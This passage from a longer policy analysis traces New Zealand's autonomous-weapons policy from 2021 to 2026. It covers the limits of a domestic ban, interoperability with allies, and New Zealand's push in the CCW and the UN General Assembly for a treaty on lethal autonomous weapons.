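There are practical reasons for his order of priorities. A New Zealand law would not restrain the countries building these weapons, and Parliament would have to settle on its own the questions of definition that diplomats had debated for years. A ban on every weapon that fitted Twyford's definition would outlaw the navy's Phalanx guns. The petition asked for a ban on "lethal" autonomous weapons, which might exempt a gun that shoots at missiles, but lawmakers would have to make that explicit.

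Parliament could still ban the development and use of weapons that target people while allowing ship defences. In an August 2021 article for The Conversation, Jeremy Moses, Geoffrey Ford and Sian Troath suggested that domestic legislation might "expose a lack of serious commitment to principle" on the government's part, although they expected it to meet the same political and economic resistance as a treaty. A select committee eventually reported on the petition, and in a December 2022 statement published by Scoop, the campaign regretted that the report did not reflect the urgency of the issue.

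### Allies and industry

In his announcement, Twyford gave two assurances that were in the paper he had taken to ministers but are not among the clauses they agreed. He said the policy was consistent with "maintaining interoperability with key defence partners", and that it would leave New Zealand's technology companies free to pursue peaceful uses of AI. Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces to operate together, which can range from having compatible radios to sharing information about where the enemy is.

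There is a good case for the first assurance. New Zealand has small armed forces, and if a treaty barred them from working with any country that used a prohibited weapon, they might have to withdraw from operations with Australia and the United States. The nuclear-free policy had already damaged defence relations with Washington, which took decades to recover fully. But a ban can allow joint operations. The treaty on cluster munitions lets its members join military operations with countries outside the treaty that might use the weapon, though members may not use it themselves. New Zealand could seek a similar clause for autonomous weapons and still argue for a strict prohibition.

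Cabinet's test applies to weapons and how they behave, whereas a ban on a technique such as machine learning would also catch harmless products. Officials added in 2024 that autonomous weapons could themselves harm industry. If the weapons caused devastation that nobody could control, they wrote, the public might lose trust in AI more generally, which would hurt useful products too.

Critics doubted that the government could keep both its partners and its principles for long. Troath (2022), in *What will Australia's pursuit of 'killer robots' do to the trans-Tasman alliance?*, argued that Australia and New Zealand might need to clarify their positions. Australia was developing the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted ones, as well as three types of very large underwater vehicle and self-driving trucks. It hoped to keep a technological edge over China, save soldiers'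 lives and win export orders. Troath could not tell from New Zealand's phrase "predictable or controllable" which such systems it wanted to ban. She thought this vagueness left more room for misunderstanding than the nuclear dispute had, because it is clear whether a submarine has a reactor.

Her criticism is fair, but the vagueness was also useful to Twyford. It let the foreign ministry and the Defence Force support the same policy without first agreeing on which Australian or American projects it condemned. But it also meant that New Zealand postponed the argument with its partners while its equipment became more closely connected with theirs.

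That connection raises a problem that a ban on New Zealand's own weapons would not solve. When New Zealanders train or deploy with American forces, they communicate over American networks, and the United States controls partners' access, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *OIA 2025 5426 List of formal advice about CJADC2* (2025), a reply to an official information request. The Defence Force added that national policy caveats guide what its personnel do on multinational missions. Such caveats can stop a New Zealander from operating a weapon, but they do less to limit what a partner's weapon does with information that a New Zealander has supplied. RNZ's *Killer robot advisory group shut down at 'critical time'* (2024) reported that Tom Gregory, a University of Auckland academic who sat on the ministry's working group, asked whether people wanted the Defence Force to serve alongside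 militaries equipped with autonomous weapons at all.

The pressure to connect with partners' systems has since increased. In a briefing to Parliament on warfare after 2035, the Defence Force described very fast targeting, integrated with other countries' systems, as "non-negotiable" for forces that want to fight alongside partners. RNZ's *'Machines will play an increasing role in targeting'* (2026) reported that algorithms would increasingly find, classify and rank targets, while people verified and authorised them. If a person authorises each strike, the system falls outside the definition that ministers noted in 2021, so neither the ban nor the controls they agreed to seek would apply to it, even if that person had only a few seconds to decide.

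## December 2021 to November 2026: the treaty push in the United Nations

New Zealand announced its policy less than two weeks before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 13 December 2021. Its diplomats wanted a "forward-leaning mandate" for the Group of Governmental Experts, but the group had just failed to recommend one. The experts had met for 20 days between August and 8 December, more than in any earlier year, but agreed on only a few paragraphs, according to Bruun's chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*.

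New Zealand spoke on the opening day. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* does not name the speaker, a man, and nothing shows that he was Twyford. New Zealand argued that states had created the CCW to respond to new weapons and to changing public opinion about what people should have to endure in war. It said the forum could not keep opening discussions on urgent problems without finishing them (Acheson, 2021, *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference*).

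### How consensus produced a weak mandate

The expert group's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, had proposed that states record their progress in a political declaration, then give the experts a new mandate to work towards an "instrument" regulating the weapons. Several delegations wanted the mandate to specify a treaty. The United States insisted that the mandate should not prejudge the outcome, and some states disliked even the word "instrument" because it suggested a treaty. Russia and India wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

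Under the consensus rule, the states that wanted least could hold out until the others gave way. The conference adopted a compromise reached in informal talks, under which the experts would "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" over ten days in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20 days. A "measure" could be anything from a treaty to a handbook. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for this outcome.

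On the last day, Switzerland read out a complaint on behalf of 16 states, including New Zealand. They said vetoes should be used "responsibly and seldom", and only after every other option has been tried. Six of the 16 were NATO allies of the United States, so the frustration extended beyond governments that usually oppose American weapons policy.

### The opponents' reasons

The four states' arguments differed. Russia said existing humanitarian law was enough, and Winston Peters had told New Zealand campaigners much the same in 2019. Russia would, however, accept a non-binding manual. India considered weapons reviews a national matter and thought the chair's text too prescriptive. Israel preferred to clarify existing law and joined the United States and Canada in opposing "human control" as the agreed standard.

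The United States went further, arguing that the law of war does not explicitly require human involvement and that handing some tasks to machines could help armies obey the law, because the machines might be more accurate. It proposed that states spend two years considering a voluntary "code of conduct". Human Rights Watch reported that the idea received little support, and feared that voluntary measures would allow widespread use of the weapons. Two years on a code would also have taken up most of the experts' limited meeting time.

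The American argument about accuracy is serious, since banning weapons that spared civilians could lead to more deaths. But it is mainly an argument against a total ban, which New Zealand did not want either. A weapon that is accurate, predictable and under sufficient control could pass the test New Zealand's Cabinet had agreed in November. In 2024 the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade added that even if a machine could make the judgements the law requires, someone would still have to be held accountable for its violations.

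Opponents and supporters were also closer on substance than the result suggests. Bruun found an emerging consensus that rules should depend on how armies use the weapons, and that states should prohibit weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The United States was among the states that favoured rules based on use, but it resisted a commitment to make the rules binding.

### Forty states or sixty-eight

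Supporters of a treaty said that a few countries had blocked the majority, but they disagreed on the numbers. Human Rights Watch listed 40 states that had called for new law, including New Zealand and China, though China had called for a ban only on use. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* put the number at 68. The convention has about 125 parties, so 40 is roughly a third and 68 is a slim majority.

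The gap probably comes from group statements. Human Rights Watch noted that dozens more countries had endorsed the goal only through regional groups or the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing states, and it left them off its list. Stop Killer Robots presumably counted some of them but cannot have counted them all, because adding every African Union member to the 40 would already give 84. The higher figure may therefore include governments that had never made the demand in their own name.

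### Twyford's last year as minister

Stop Killer Robots took some hope from the failure. It named Twyford and Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, as examples of emerging political leadership, and predicted that states would now negotiate outside the CCW. Cabinet's policy allowed New Zealand to join such a process, but it did not start one. New Zealand kept working in Geneva and, increasingly, through the United Nations General Assembly.

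After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Twyford replaced a message he had already recorded for the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating body in Geneva. He had called the original "sombre but hopeful". The new one condemned the invasion and Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats. The text published by the foreign ministry (MFAT), *New Zealand Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control*, contains one sentence on autonomous weapons, in which Twyford said they needed "urgent multilateral action through prohibition and regulation". He ended by telling the Conference that it needed more than talk. The invasion also made his push for a treaty harder, because New Zealand needed the consent of the Russian government, which it was now publicly accusing of aggression.

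That year MFAT set up its working group of officials and outside experts, chaired by an official and with an initial mandate of twelve months. The ministry chose the outside members from people in industry, universities, civil society and Māori communities who had expressed interest. It wanted them to help officials "test assumptions and views", but they had no power to make decisions.

New Zealand also funded work by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, including a workshop in Geneva, to identify where states already agreed. The contribution was modest but sensible for a small country, since the 2021 compromise had left the experts free to discuss almost anything.

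By October, New Zealand was openly criticising progress in the CCW. Its ambassador in New York, Carolyn Schwalger, called it "inadequate" and regretted that some states were frustrating a growing majority (MFAT, *United Nations General Assembly*, 2022). On 21 October Nicholas Clutterbuck, a policy adviser, described new binding rules as one of the most pressing items on the disarmament agenda. His speech, from the debate on conventional weapons, is a separate MFAT text with the same title. Both officials were carrying out a policy that Twyford had taken to Cabinet.

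The same day, Austria delivered the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) on behalf of 70 states to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. New Zealand, Australia, Britain and the United States signed it, but Russia, India and Israel did not. The signatories recognised the two-tier approach, which New Zealand's policy also followed in outline.

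The 70 states could agree because they left the hardest questions open. They called for "internationally agreed rules and limits" but did not say that these must be binding. Experts had argued over whether the law requires human control, judgement or involvement, and the states listed all three, with "appropriate" in front. Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* found the statement more important for its politics than for its wording. The statement is weak evidence of Twyford's influence, because the two-tier approach was already gaining support in Geneva before New Zealand adopted it. But it showed New Zealand and its main military partners endorsing the same outline, less than a year after critics had warned that the policy could divide them.

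### A policy that outlasted its minister

Twyford left office on 1 February 2023, a week after Chris Hipkins replaced Jacinda Ardern as prime minister. New Zealand's diplomats continued the policy. That May, John Borrie told the expert group that "the face of conflict is changing before our eyes" and asked it to work more urgently, according to the New Zealand Delegation's *Meeting of the High Contracting Parties* (2023).

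Later that year New Zealand co-sponsored General Assembly resolution 78/241, adopted on 22 December 2023, which stressed the urgent need to address the risks of autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General to report on them. The Assembly decides such resolutions by vote, so neither Russia nor the United States can veto one, but a resolution does not oblige anyone to negotiate. New Zealand's officials wrote in their 2024 submission that the Assembly had another advantage, because every UN member can take part in it, whereas the CCW then had 126 parties, most of them in the "Global North".

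The CCW also gave its experts a new mandate that year, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The mandate included the word "instrument", which some states had resisted in 2021, but made clear that the instrument did not have to be a treaty.

A coalition led by the National Party took office in New Zealand in November 2023, and Peters, who had not backed a treaty in 2019, became foreign minister again. The new government reconfirmed the policy in January 2024, though it could easily have dropped it. Clutterbuck, by then a diplomat in Geneva, told the expert group so in a speech that MFAT published as *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The reconfirmation matters more than any of the speeches made under Labour,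 because a policy that depends on one minister usually disappears when the government changes.

A briefing that January told the new ministers that New Zealand needed to preserve access to technology relevant to its security and to working with its partners, according to RNZ's *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024). The briefing added that human oversight had to accompany the technology.

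In February the Defence Ministry recommended endorsing the American political declaration on military AI. No other country had joined when the United States first issued the text in 2023, and New Zealand backed it only after the Americans had changed it in ways that released papers do not explain. Officials argued mainly that voluntary efforts had some value and that New Zealand wanted to be "part of important discussions alongside partners". The advice, quoted in RNZ's *Military robots and thinking trucks* (2025), also committed New Zealand to keep advocating new rules.

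Edwina Hughes of the New Zealand campaign warned in 2021 that states could use voluntary declarations to delay a treaty. New Zealand's own conduct since then has not confirmed her fear. In April 2024 it told a second Vienna conference that it hoped the world would take "the right turn at this crossroads", and in May it asked the Secretary-General for binding prohibitions and regulation, while again rejecting a "blanket ban". It is much harder to tell whether the declaration made it easier for other governments to avoid a treaty.

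The May submission described several dangers in more detail than Twyford usually had. Officials thought it "almost certain" that autonomous weapons would spread, and that armed groups would eventually obtain them. They thought some governments might turn the weapons on their own citizens. They also worried that leaders would use force more readily if machines did the fighting, and that biased data could cause a weapon to target the wrong people. The concern about armed groups is hard to reconcile with the approach New Zealand favours, because a treaty binds states, and groups that ignore the law of war will not obey a new protocol. A treaty could still make the weapons scarcer by limiting what states develop and export.

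Officials wrote that the international community was "some way from a definitive answer" on how much human control is enough, the question at the centre of Twyford's case. New Zealand did not offer its own answer. The working group might have helped to produce one, but the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade describes the group's meetings as "currently paused". The pause is in tension with the submission, in which officials objected that outside experts and campaigners were losing access to the CCW and credited such people with much of the past progress on conventional weapons.

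### From a text to a proposal for negotiations

The Netherlands took the chair of the expert group and from 2024 drafted a "rolling text", a list of possible treaty elements that it revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted the statement to the CCW's annual meeting that November on behalf of 44 states, including New Zealand. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* lists the 44 states.

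The 44 included France and Germany, though France had been one of the states warning against premature regulation in 2021. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were not among them, so New Zealand was the only member of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of those five countries, to say it was ready to negotiate. Its partners had joined it in 2022, when the text was general and did not require states to start work on a treaty.

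New Zealand also kept up its efforts in New York, where it was one of 21 sponsors of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a UN General Assembly draft resolution from October of that year.

In September 2026 the experts agreed on a set of elements, after American and Russian representatives had pushed to delete or weaken widely supported provisions. The following month Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed turning the elements into a treaty, according to Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, published by the advocacy group Lex International. Under their proposal, the experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol, which would be the convention's sixth, to the CCW's annual meeting that year.

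New Zealand was therefore one of the seven states behind the formal proposal in October, and the Associated Press named the same seven in November. This does not show that New Zealand led them. When the experts finished in September, Lex International credited Brazil, Ireland and Norway with leading the effort to start negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. Norway was not one of the seven.

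The proposal left negotiators to decide which weapons to ban. This made it easier to support, but it also meant New Zealand had still not pressed for the ban on weapons targeting people that campaigners had wanted since 2021. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for such a ban as the conference approached.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the committee that would handle the mandate, released a slower version on 23 October. He proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Six days later, 163 countries voted in the First Committee for a new resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The vote was a sign of broad concern, but fewer states wanted a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted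 130 in favour of one and only about a dozen opposed, including Israel, Russia and the United States, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

The conference began on 16 November and ran a day over, to Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the proposal by New Zealand and the other six fell short. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

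Izumi Nakamitsu, still the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short, since Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The experts who meet in 2027 will start from agreed elements and have a date to work towards, whereas those who met in 2022 had ten days and no text. But the seven states had asked for a protocol, and the parties postponed the decision on whether to have one. The consensus rule still applies, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a binding text in 2028.
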